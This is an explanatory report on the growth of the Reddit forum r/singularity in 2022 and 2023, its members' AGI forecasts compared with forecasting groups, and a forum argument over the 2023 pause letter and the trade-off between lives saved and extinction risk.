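# The Reddit forum r/singularity in 2022 and 2023: its growth and its expectations of artificial general intelligence

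## What r/singularity was and how fast it grew

r/singularity is a forum on the website Reddit about the idea that machine intelligence will one day overtake human intelligence and transform civilisation. It opened in January 2008 and stayed small for more than a decade. At the end of 2021 it had roughly 130,000 members. Two years later it had about 1.7 million, and in late 2026 about 4 million. In between, the company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT (on 30 November 2022) and its stronger model GPT-4 (in March 2023). Because people on the forum liked to put dates on things, they left a public record of when enthusiasts expected human-level AI, and of how they argued about it while the technology was changing under them.

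Reddit consists of many thousands of such forums, called subreddits. Each deals with one subject, volunteer moderators run it, and its name begins with "r/". A member is an account that has subscribed, which takes one click and adds the forum's posts to that account's feed. Most members never write anything. Readers can vote each post and comment up or down, and Reddit uses the votes to order the page, so a visitor mostly sees what earlier visitors liked. A comment that gets a few early upvotes moves near the top, where more people read it and vote for it. One that goes against what most readers think moves down the page, where few people see it.

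The word in the forum's name dates back to at least 1958. That year, according to Know Your Meme's *The Singularity*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote of a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. A machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity could also design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the term "singularity" in a 1993 essay, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised it further with a 2005 book.

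In April 2024, the forum's description defined the technological singularity as the hypothetical moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, after which nobody can foresee the course of history. It also said that Vinge expected this before 2030 and Kurzweil around 2045. Both men formed these views long before anyone had built a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

Nearly every argument on the forum uses two abbreviations. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. ASI, artificial superintelligence, means AI far more capable than any human. The meaning of ASI is fairly clear, but people disagree about what counts as AGI. For one person it is a system that can keep up in any conversation, and for another it is a system that could take over any office job. The dates that members offered are therefore hard to compare,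 because two people who agree about everything AI will do can still name AGI dates many years apart.

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) gives 28 January 2008 as the forum's creation date, the same day as r/AGI and three days after r/technology. Know Your Meme gives 29 January, and a time zone difference could explain the extra day. The forum's one-line statement of purpose covers "Everything pertaining to the technological singularity and related topics", with AI and human enhancement as examples. The longer description presents a community that studies the creation of superintelligence, predicts it for the near future, and believes that people ought to act deliberately so that the singularity benefits humanity. Both people who fear the technology and people who are eager for it could hold that last belief.

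### Counting the members

Reddit shows only a forum's current member count, so its past growth has to be reconstructed from other sources. The best is The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, an entry in a directory of online communities, which lists how many members the forum gained each year. The forum never gained more than 8,000 members a year from 2013 to 2018. It gained 17,000 in 2019, 33,000 in 2020 and 42,000 in 2021. The list has no entry for 2022. It shows gains of 1.6 million in 2023, 1.8 million in 2024, 342,000 in 2025 and 223,000 in the first eleven months of 2026.

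These gains add up to about 129,000 members at the end of 2021, 1.73 million at the end of 2023, 3.53 million at the end of 2024 and 3.87 million at the end of 2025.

The sums roughly match actual counts. *Subreddits Similar To*, a page from the Reddit post alert service Notifier, listed the forum at 3,809,357 members no later than 9 January 2026. The running total is 62,000 higher, an error of under 2%. Rounding would produce an error of about that size, since "1.6 million" can mean anything from 1.55 to 1.65 million and "1.8 million" is equally imprecise. The sums also fit the 2,264,966 subscribers shown on the forum's front page in late April 2024.

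The Hive Index has no 2022 entry for r/singularity or for other AI forums, so the gap comes from how the figures were collected, not from anything that happened on r/singularity. People who joined in 2022 are more likely to be included in the 2023 entry than missing from the list, because the running totals are already slightly above the real counts, and rounding leaves room for at most a few tens of thousands of missing members. The 1.6 million is therefore best read as the combined gain for 2022 and 2023, and the list doesn't show how many of those people joined before ChatGPT was released.

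Only one membership count from 2022 or 2023 seems to exist. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports over 955,000 members in about June or July 2023, so the forum very probably had fewer than a million when GPT-4 came out. It passed two million only in the first four months of 2024, and its largest yearly gain came that year, after the period this report covers.

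### How much of the rise was its own

Nearly every forum about AI grew in these years. The Hive Index's *About r/ArtificialInteligence* [sic] and *About r/artificial* list yearly gains for two general AI forums, and adding up those gains gives each forum's total.

| End of year | r/singularity | r/ArtificialInteligence | r/artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 129,000 | 70,000 | 148,000 |
| 2023 | 1.73 million | 359,000 | 639,000 |
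| 2024 | 3.53 million | 1.12 million | 981,000 |
| 2025 | 3.87 million | 1.65 million | 1.19 million |

At the end of 2021, r/singularity was slightly smaller than r/artificial. Over the next two years, r/artificial grew about fourfold, r/ArtificialInteligence about fivefold and r/singularity more than thirteenfold. If r/singularity had grown only as fast as the other two, it would have ended 2023 with about 560,000 to 660,000 members. By this rough measure, the general rise in interest in AI explains around a third of its gain, leaving about a million members unexplained. Reddit's own growth explains little of the rest. According to Social Media Today, the site reported 57 million daily users in its 2022 review of the year and 70 million in 2023, a rise of less than a quarter.

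r/ChatGPT grew faster still. It opened on 1 December 2022, one day after the chatbot, and had 2.8 million members by the time of Sherwood News' *Subpar*, an article from later in 2023. The Hive Index's *12 Online Communities for GPT* has it at 11.8 million in 2026. So r/singularity was not the main place on Reddit where newcomers to AI ended up. It did far better than the general AI forums and worse than the one with the product's name on it.

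ChatGPT may have brought the first wave of new members and GPT-4 the second, but the only evidence for either is timing. Monthly counts from November 2022 to December 2023 would help test this, but none have been found. The Hive Index gives monthly figures only for the most recent year.

The few available counts suggest that the forum gained roughly 130,000 members a month from mid-2023 to the end of that year, about 140,000 a month in the first four months of 2024, and about 150,000 a month over the rest of 2024. In 2025 the figure fell to under 30,000 a month. Membership therefore grew at a nearly steady rate for a year and a half before it mostly stopped growing, which doesn't look much like a series of bursts after product releases. *Exploratory Data Analysis*, a student project on fifteen subreddits between June 2023 and July 2024, did find short bursts in posting and voting, which often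 jumped in the two weeks after a new model came out. For most models, activity returned to normal within four to six weeks.

Reddit's recommendations may explain the steady growth. If the site was suggesting r/singularity to new accounts, or to people who had looked at other AI forums, members would have kept arriving steadily for as long as the suggestions lasted. The drop in 2025 also suggests this. r/singularity's yearly gain fell by about 80%, while r/artificial's fell by under 40% and r/ArtificialInteligence's by 30%, a difference that a general loss of interest in AI would not explain. But this is a guess based on the shape of the growth curve, and Reddit has not published figures that would confirm it or rule it out. Nobody can reconstruct the growth rates from before mid-2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were new.

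### Members, posters and what remains of the threads

Only a small minority of r/singularity's 1.7 million members took part in its discussions. The student project counted 37,112 posts and 1,166,552 comments over the fourteen months it covered. That is about 2,700 comments a day, or fewer than three for every thousand members. Posts still drew a lot of discussion by Reddit's standards, with an average of 31 comments each, compared with 12 on r/ChatGPT.

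The number of posts per month also seems to have stayed roughly level between the end of November 2022 and June 2025, while the forum's membership multiplied. Pessianzadeh and colleagues counted 77,729 posts on r/singularity in that period, or about 2,500 a month. The student project's data, which cover a shorter period, average about 2,650 a month. The two datasets may treat removed posts differently, so the small difference between these rates means little.

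r/ChatGPT followed a similar pattern. Sherwood News reported that daily comments there had dropped to about half their April 2023 level, even though the membership was still rising. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from the forum's first three years, leaving out very short posts and those that drew almost no replies. Some 89,000 accounts wrote them, about one and a half posts each, on a forum with many millions of subscribers. Membership is a poor guide to activity partly because it rarely falls. As ARRG's *how reddit grows*, a page from the University of Alabama, points out, when a forum dries up its subscribers may not notice, or may not bother to leave.

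Qi and colleagues collected 33,912 comments about AI from 388 subreddits between ChatGPT's release and 8 June 2023. r/singularity had the most, with 6,797. They attributed this to its 955,000 members, "who actively engage" in the conversation, but their table lists only 2,674 comment authors for the forum. The ranking is also doubtful because the sample includes only 853 comments from r/ChatGPT for the whole half-year, while Sherwood News reports that people wrote 5,800 there on a single day in May.

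Qi and colleagues' finding on mood is more useful, at least as a rough guide. They had a ChatGPT model label each comment positive, neutral or negative. Positive comments outnumbered negative ones on r/singularity, while the reverse was true on r/technology, r/Futurology and r/artificial. The labels were decent but not excellent, with an F1 score of 0.7 (1 is perfect) against 200 comments that two researchers had labelled by hand. A positive comment could also be about anything from a handy writing tool to hopes of ending death, so the result does not measure how many people expected the singularity or when they expected it.

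The largest study that includes the forum is even less helpful on that point. Pessianzadeh and colleagues studied whether Reddit users trust generative AI, meaning systems like ChatGPT that produce text or images. From nearly two million posts on 39 subreddits, they kept the 230,576 that mentioned such systems and had text in the body. Paid annotators labelled a sample, with five people per post, and a language model labelled the rest. Of all these posts, 31% expressed trust, 26% expressed distrust, and most of the rest expressed neither. The study reports these results for the 39 forums combined, not for r/singularity separately. Only 9,111 of the posts, about 4%, came from r/singularity, compared with 109,448 from r/ChatGPT. Requiring text in the body would have excluded bare links to news stories (r/technology kept 13 posts out of 128,322). "Trust" in this study mostly meant that the tool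 worked, so someone who found ChatGPT unreliable but expected AGI by 2027 would count as distrustful.

The remaining evidence is the threads themselves, which are vivid but can't serve as a poll, because people chose whether to comment and votes pushed some comments to the top. Many upvotes on a comment show that its view was popular among the readers who saw it and voted, but they don't measure the share of members who held that view.

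The threads are also unevenly preserved. Researchers can get Reddit posts in bulk from archives such as Pushshift and Arctic Shift. Pessianzadeh and colleagues used both, but their paper reports totals, not conversations. Ordinary readers can open many r/singularity threads from this time only in a copy on a University of Stuttgart server. One is Beepboopbop8's *My case against the “Pause Giant AI Experiments” open letter*, where members argue over the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 request for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The threads found in that copy run from about November 2022 to the end of March 2023, covering the arrival of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4 and the first days of the argument about a pause. Readers can find far fewer complete conversations from the rest of 2023, when the forum gained perhaps half of that year's new members.

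## How members' forecasts of AGI moved, from late 2022 to GPT-4

Members of r/singularity were bringing their AGI forecasts forward even before ChatGPT came out. In a thread from November 2022, shortly before its release, one member recalled thinking at the start of the year that the singularity was 30 or 40 years off, but now expected AGI between 2025 and 2027. Another had moved from 2045 to 2030, and another from 2040 to about 2033. Nobody in the thread reported moving to a later date.

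Image generators had done much to change members' minds. These programs, which turn a written description into a picture, improved so fast during 2022 that anyone with a good graphics card could soon run one at home. One member could not imagine the singularity taking more than four years. A sceptic answered that their debit card would expire in five, and that this seemed slightly more likely to happen first. The first member replied that an artist asked in 2016 when AI would make art would probably have said "never", and that worried artists were now posting on the forum.

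The same month, ryusan8989 asked members what they expected from 2023. The answers with the most upvotes were fairly modest. In the top comment, with 102 upvotes, a member guessed that GPT-4 would be the biggest thing in AI that year. Two members got 56 each, one for predicting better video and 3D models from text and the other for predicting that image generators would learn to draw hands. Serious forecasts of AGI got fewer upvotes. One for AGI by 2025 got 11, one for 2024 got five and one for 2026 got four. A joke that AGI would come out on 1 January 2023 got 25. Votes are weak evidence, but these don't suggest that members favored the earliest dates.

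### Why they expected it soon

Much of the argument was about whether making models larger would be enough to produce AGI. In May 2022 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had presented Gato, a single model that could play video games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. A member called TemetN predicted that a bigger Gato would appear in 2023 and confirm that "scale is all we need". On this view, researchers already have the right basic design, and a larger model with more data and computing power will become generally intelligent without further discoveries. Another member said that if this were true, AGI should arrive by the end of 2023, but wasn't convinced that it was. TemetN predicted a fairly undemanding kind of AGI, with no desires of its own, for 2025.

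Other members doubted that model size mattered most. One thought OpenAI was now gaining more from better training than from bigger models. Another wrote that language models could not do maths or make analogies, and that a human brain learns what a chair is without trillions of pictures or gigawatts of power. This was probably the most serious objection in the thread, but the only person who replied accused the member of having paid no attention since about 2014.

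Some members also thought that AI progress was beginning to speed itself up. SoylentRox gave examples: software that automates part of the design of AI models, the transformer (the design behind modern language models), and specialised chips. Each would be part of an eventual AGI, and each also made further research faster. Visible progress would also attract money. In SoylentRox's rough arithmetic, progress equalled the gain from feedback multiplied by funding. If the gain is 2 and a recession cuts funding to a quarter, progress halves. If the gain is 10, progress still rises to two and a half times its old rate. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the gain, which SoylentRox admitted not knowing. When another member said that companies would keep spending through a recession, SoylentRox pointed to layoffs at Intel and Amazon and the closure of the self-driving car company Argo AI.

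Another thread that month, Singularian2501's *AGI Content / reasons for short timelines ~ 10 Years or less until AGI*, prompted an argument about whose forecasts to trust. One member thought the people building the best systems were the most qualified to predict the field. Another replied that several of those people expected AGI by 2030, naming DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. The angriest participant, AsuhoChinami, called it "mathematically impossible" for seven more years like 2022 to pass without AGI, though nobody knew how far away AGI was, so the conclusion didn't follow. AsuhoChinami later apologised for being rude, blaming eleven years of arguing with condescending sceptics.

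### The dates in one thread

Seven members gave usable dates in the November thread that opened this section, some for AGI, some for the singularity and some for both. Three also gave dates for full-dive virtual reality (FDVR), an imagined technology that would feed experiences directly to the brain and feel as real as life.

| Member | AGI | Singularity | FDVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought 30 to 40 years at the start of 2022 | 2025–2027 | | 2026–2028 |
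| Could not imagine more than four years | | By late 2026 | |
| Gave a year-by-year schedule | 2027–2030 | 2036 at the latest | 2027–2030 |
| Had expected 2045 | By 2030 | | |
| Had expected 2040 | | About 2033 | |
| Thought others were overreacting to language models | 2030–2040 | 2045–2055 | 2035–2045 |
| Did not expect AGI soon | Around 2100 or later | | |

The five AGI forecasts run from 2025 to about 2100. Their median is 2030, taking the midpoint of each range. The mean is 2044, but only because one person said the end of the century. The singularity forecasts run from 2026 to 2055, with a median between 2033 and 2036.

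The member who said "something like 2033" didn't say which event they meant. The table lists it as a singularity date because most of the other short answers were about the singularity. If that member meant AGI, the middle AGI date moves to 2031 or 2032. The tally leaves out forecasts of "proto-AGI", several jokes, and one member's estimate that the implants in cyberpunk fiction were 75 to 150 years away.

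Five AGI dates and four singularity dates are too few to show what the forum's members generally expected, and people with a striking date in mind have more reason to post one. A reader of *2023 in AI predictions*, a list on the discussion site LessWrong, complained that it recorded mainly short timelines. Its compiler replied that long ones had perhaps not stood out because they seemed like the default. Long timelines could easily be underrepresented on r/singularity for the same reason. The forum's annual "Singularity Predictions" threads would allow a better comparison, since members answered a similar question each year, but searches have not found the threads for 2023 and 2024.

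### What forecasters outside the forum expected

The middle AGI date of 2030 was early by the standards of the time, but some serious forecasters' estimates were not much later. In January 2023, eight members of Samotsvety, a group with a strong record on shorter-range questions, gave AGI a mean probability of 31% by 2030, with individual answers between 20% and 40% (Samotsvety, 2023). The year by which they thought AGI had even odds of arriving averaged 2041. A member of r/singularity who said "2030" presumably thought AGI was at least 50% likely by then, compared with Samotsvety's 31%.

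The forecasts of superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) were much further from the forum's. Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on political and economic questions a year or so ahead. The tournament ran for four months in 2022, closing to forecasts on 31 October, and had 169 participants and prizes for good reasoning. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reported that the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The five AI specialists who answered gave 9%.

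These groups were partly forecasting different things. Samotsvety forecast when an AI could pass for human under hostile questioning, against a very knowledgeable person who could consult experts. One question for the superforecasters was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would be convinced that AGI existed. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, had a weak and a strong definition of AGI, and its dates for the two were twelve years apart.

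| Forecasters | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Five forum members, November 2022 | AGI, as each understood it | Middle date 2030 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | Weak AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | Strong AGI | 50% by 2040 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | AI passes as human against a well-informed rival | 31% by 2030 |
| Superforecasters, October 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030 |
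| Superforecasters, October 2022 | One AI passes four set tests | 50% by 2060 |
| Superforecasters, after the tournament | Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or changes the world as much | 13% by 2070 |

The superforecasters' answers depended heavily on how AGI was defined. They gave a 50% chance that by 2060 one system would pass four tests: a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it, expert questions in many fields, interview-level programming problems, and learning an old Atari game quickly. In the follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance that AI could take over human work by 2070. That survey did not reward accuracy, and most respondents had not given a date for the four tests, but Hadshar found that the median date among those who had was also 2060.

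But different definitions can't explain the whole gap. According to Hadshar, the four tests were harder than Metaculus's weak AGI and easier than its strong AGI. Metaculus forecasters expected strong AGI by 2040. The superforecasters expected slower progress, since they thought an easier goal would be reached twenty years later.

Forecasts outside the forum also moved closer during 2022. Hadshar quotes one tournament team as noting that Metaculus's weak AGI date had moved six years closer that year, and as mentioning Gato among the models that had surprised people. In answer to a different question, the same team wrote that a Metaculus AGI date had fallen by 15 years within months, the same shift as that of the forum member who went from 2045 to 2030. The tournament teams also argued about whether scale was enough, as members of r/singularity did.

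### ChatGPT and GPT-4

The surviving threads contain little sign that ChatGPT's release changed when members expected AGI. In November, TemetN had predicted 2025, and in December they still expected AGI around the middle of the decade, though this is only one person over one month. Little change would make sense, because people who followed AI closely already knew OpenAI's earlier language models and were waiting for GPT-4. In *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor similarly said that their AGI date had barely moved, but that they now expected narrower AI to change schools and workplaces sooner.

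By December some members were discussing what would happen after AGI. One expected superintelligence to follow within 10 to 15 years, because people could copy a working AGI into millions of machines that never rest. Another answered that civilisation is large and the physical world can't change instantly. A third expected nothing for 50 years, arguing that intelligence needs a body.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Its announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI #4*, said that GPT-4 could be hard to tell from its predecessor in casual conversation. The difference showed on complicated tasks, including exams written for people. GPT-4 won over some outsiders who had resisted the excitement. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in the computer scientist Aaronson's *On overexcitable children*, wrote that AI enthusiasts had "cried wolf for decades" and that GPT-4 was the wolf.

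About a week later, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran, Eldan and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on their experiments with an early version of GPT-4. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming, law, medicine and psychology, and made up unusual tasks so that it could not simply recall an answer. One task was to draw a unicorn using a computer language meant for technical diagrams. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early but incomplete AGI, but also reported that it was poor at planning ahead, made mistakes in arithmetic and didn't learn from experience.

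Whether GPT-4 counts as AGI depends on how much its failures matter. People had already had this argument about weaker systems. One reader discussing the LessWrong post *2022 was the year AGI arrived (just don't call it that)* granted that the systems of 2022 had flashes of human-level ability, but thought they failed too often to be called AGI. Researchers still disagreed after GPT-4 was released. In April 2023, Wired's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* reported that some scientists did not expect algorithms to surpass people any time soon.

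In mid-March 2023, a newcomer, TangyTesticles, prompted a similar disagreement on r/singularity with a question titled *Skeptical yet uninformed. New to the scene*. One member thought that the singularity had technically begun, because new open-source tools were arriving faster than anyone could follow, and that a single freely available language model, running continuously and rewriting its own code, would be enough to set it off. Another agreed, citing 4,000 AI papers a month, or "one new paper every 5 minutes", though that rate is closer to one every eleven minutes. A third, Kinexity, called language models a dead end on the way to AGI and compared them to chemical rockets for travel between galaxies. Kinexity's evidence was that ChatGPT had never asked a question back, which Kinexity would have taken as a sign that it understood something. The first member replied that these models do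 ask questions if you tell them to.

None of the three gave a date for AGI, so their exchange can't show whether GPT-4 changed anyone's forecast. All the documented shifts happened before ChatGPT.

It is also unclear whether interest in such predictions lasted on r/singularity. It declined on r/ChatGPT, where Dai and colleagues found that predictions about future development and capabilities made up a substantially smaller share of posts by late 2025 than in early 2023. They think people post about what seems new, and that users had come to see ChatGPT as an ordinary product and take its improvement for granted. The same may not have happened on r/singularity, because that forum exists for making predictions. Some of the speculation may even have moved there from r/ChatGPT.

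### What members hoped AGI would bring

Many members valued AGI mainly as a way to get something else. In the November thread, one of them called full-dive virtual reality (FDVR) the main appeal for a large share of the forum, because you would be a god inside your own simulation. Members thought the brain was too complicated for people to connect to a computer properly any time soon, so they expected AGI to invent the connection that FDVR needed. That is why the most eager member predicted FDVR only a year after AGI. Others in the thread cared more about a cure for ageing.

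Many of their hopes were more ordinary. In December 2022, TrainquilOasis1423 asked the forum *When AI automates all the jobs what are you going to do*. People replied that they wanted to play games, travel, draw, see their families and raise children. One planned to take up basketball again once medicine could reverse ageing. A member who already worked remotely while travelling expected to carry on much as before. Another expected to be poor unless they owned shares in something.

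Members also worried about money in November. One member saw no chance of the United States adopting a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, because older conservatives would never vote for it. The most eager forecaster thought they would once their children and grandchildren had no jobs.

ryusan8989 hoped to live on one day as an uploaded mind. In the meantime ryusan8989 worked as a nurse in a trauma unit, saved for retirement and lived "as if it won't happen".

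### The forecasts against late 2026

Members' predictions for 2023 were often right about what AI would do but too early. One member correctly predicted that GPT-4 would arrive in the first quarter. Another expected GPT-5 by the end of the year, but it came out in August 2025. One thought that a model would solve every problem of the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2023. AFP (2026) reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that two Chinese companies had announced perfect scores in July 2026. Another member expected AI research to take off in 2023 as AI art had in 2022. In mathematics this happened in 2026, when AI drove a wave of results that settled 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems within six months, according to djbinder (2026), *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

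The longer AGI forecasts look better. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, the forum's middle date of 2030 was reasonable or even a little late. However, this judges one forecast by another, and the group has long expected AGI early.

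Forecasts of AGI in 2024 or 2025 were too early by any demanding definition. One member expected the singularity within four years and defined it as the point when no person can do any task better than a computer. That deadline has also passed without it happening. The forecast tied to the expiry of a debit card has about a year left.

The superforecasters' 1% can't be scored until 2030, but it now looks far too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored more recent forecasts covering 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They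 reached 94% by September. The comparison didn't include r/singularity's members, but their dates for AGI were closer to the company leaders' than to the superforecasters'.

Their reasons have had mixed results. Kinexity was wrong to call language models a dead end, because the leading systems of 2026 are still built around them. That doesn't prove that scale alone was enough, since developers also changed how they train models and gave them tools to use. The feedback argument has held up well. The AI Futures Project bases its new dates mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

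Forecasts of full-dive virtual reality (FDVR) have fared worst. The earliest forecast window opened in 2026, and nothing like FDVR exists. vatsadev, in *Thoughts on FDVR*, knew of no researcher working towards it and found that hardly anyone outside r/singularity used the abbreviation. In January 2024, 3ntrope (2024) warned that it could easily be 50 to 100 years away. Developers would have to test brain implants on people, which most countries would consider unethical without a medical need. A more capable designer might produce a better implant, but would still have to wait for the trials.

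Predictions of quick social change have also done badly. One member expected mixed-reality headsets to overtake smartphones in 2026, and another thought everyone would be eating lab-grown meat by then. Most adults still work for a living, and no country pays everyone enough to live on without working. But businesses have adopted AI quickly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and according to Todd they had reached $100 billion by July.

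## The pause letter and the dispute between optimists and pessimists

On 28 March 2023, two weeks after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted every major developer to take part and outsiders to be able to verify the pause. If the companies didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose it. Under their proposal, other AI research could continue, and experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

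The signatories gave several reasons for concern, including propaganda, the loss of jobs (even fulfilling ones) and the loss of control over civilisation. Someone worried only about propaganda could sign the same letter as someone who expected human extinction, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people feared extinction.

Over 1,100 people had signed the letter by the morning of 29 March, according to Kahn (2023). The total was roughly 1,400 after two days, according to Know Your Meme's *Open Letter to Pause AI*, and had passed 30,000 by September, according to The Guardian (2023). The early totals are approximate because the institute did not verify signatures at first. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the head of the picture agency Getty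 Images.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and had spent some twenty years warning that AI smarter than people could kill everyone, refused to sign the letter. In TIME on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none, but that the signatories were "asking for too little to solve it". The letter discussed AI that could compete with humans, but he was worried about what would happen once AI was smarter than them. He argued that if researchers got that wrong the first time, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

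Yudkowsky therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big computing clusters, track the sale of specialised chips and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model. They would lower the limit over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. He wrote that they should also be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, even if its host country had never signed the agreement, and to accept some risk of nuclear war. Some readers saw this as ordinary enforcement of a serious treaty, while others thought that bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be suicidal. Within days, a Fox News reporter asked about the article at a White House press briefing.

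Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. CAIS later explained that it had aimed to establish agreement about the risk, whereas the pause letter had called for a specific policy on a clear schedule. The statement was much easier to sign because it didn't require signatories to stop doing anything.

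### An argument about lives saved and lives lost

By the end of March, Beepboopbop8 had started a thread on r/singularity against the letter. The surviving part is mainly an exchange between an optimist and a pessimist. Searches found no other forum threads about the letter, and none about the *TIME* article or the extinction statement, so this exchange shows how two members argued but not which side was more popular.

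The optimist, who a few months earlier had predicted AGI for 2025, wanted to prioritize the lives that AI could save. If advanced AI will one day cure cancer, delaying it means that some people will die of cancer who would otherwise have lived. The pessimist called this "facile", arguing that nobody could prioritize those lives without knowing how many people the technology might eventually kill, and that the result could conceivably be "two steps forward, all the steps back".

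The optimist answered that people already knew an unusual amount about the risks and benefits, and could weigh the probable results. The optimist argued that a very good outcome required only that AI get past a few bottlenecks, which it had arguably done already, while the catastrophe Yudkowsky predicted required a series of assumptions that earlier examples didn't support.

A forecast does become less likely with each extra assumption it needs. If a catastrophe depends on five independent assumptions, each 80% likely, its probability is only about 33%. But the good outcome also requires that developers can make a very capable system do what they intend, and that whoever controls it shares the benefits. The optimist seems to have counted only the assumptions behind the catastrophe. Earlier examples are also of little help here, because nobody had yet built a machine smarter than people.

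The pessimist's objection has a weakness too. If nobody can estimate how much harm AI might do, nobody can estimate how much harm a pause would prevent, so ignorance alone doesn't favour stopping. The objection is stronger if it rests on irreversibility, because people could still develop a cure after a pause but couldn't recover from extinction.

The optimist then asked whether investing in the field was really more dangerous than "the current corporate piecemeal situation". Instead of answering directly, the pessimist posted a long statement in the voice of an AI language model, begging people to destroy it and outlaw anything like it. Its argument was that AGI might become ASI within weeks or months, that people tend to react to dangers only after they appear, and that a panicking humanity might start a fight with a machine it couldn't beat. The statement reads like something ChatGPT wrote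 on request, and the pessimist may have meant it as a joke, a serious plea or both. The only reply was a joke about the pessimist's username.

### How much risk for how much gain

Neither member used numbers, but rough ones help show what they disagreed about. About 60 million people die each year, or 30 million in six months. Suppose, very generously to the optimist, that advanced AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, and that a six-month pause would delay it by exactly six months. The pause would then lead to 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 0.4 percentage points. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, 0.2 points would be enough.

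To be justified, Yudkowsky's proposed ban would have to reduce the risk of extinction far more than the pause would. On the same assumptions, a 30-year ban would lead to 1.8 billion deaths, so it would need to lower the risk by more than 20 percentage points. Yudkowsky thought extinction was close to certain without a ban, so he could accept that many deaths. Someone who put the risk at 5% could not, but might still support the six-month pause.

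Much of this disagreement is about facts: how many deaths AI could prevent and how soon, how likely a catastrophe is, and whether researchers would learn anything useful during a pause. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short to solve the problem. If six months of safety work would have achieved nothing, the letter's critics were right to reject it, even if the danger was enormous.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same probabilities. The calculation above counts only people alive today. If future generations count too, extinction would mean the loss of vastly more than 8 billion lives, and a long delay becomes easy to defend. Nick Bostrom argued two decades earlier that, on a utilitarian view, lowering the risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. People who care mainly about those alive today have much more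 reason to hurry, because if AGI took another 50 years, most of today's adults would die before it could help them.

Some members of r/singularity wanted AI to advance quickly because they hoped it would cure ageing. An old or seriously ill person who expected such a cure might reasonably accept a risk that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse. But a catastrophe would kill both, and the letter's supporters objected that AI companies were imposing this risk on billions of people who had never agreed to it.

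### Whether companies would stop, and who would gain

Outside r/singularity, many critics thought a pause would fail because somebody, most likely in China, would carry on. The optimist and pessimist on the forum didn't discuss this objection. The letter had partly anticipated it by calling for a pause that covered all the main developers and that outsiders could check. Supporters added that American companies were probably years ahead, and that the Chinese government had no more reason than anyone else to want a machine it couldn't control.

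Convolutions, a LessWrong user, described the difficulty using game theory. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather stop if the other does, so both will stop if each can verify that the other has. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing no matter what the other does, so verification isn't enough and someone has to punish those who break the agreement. Convolutions thought that commercial pressure at home could turn the first situation into the second, but hoped to be wrong. The letter relied on verification at first and called for governments to step in if that failed.

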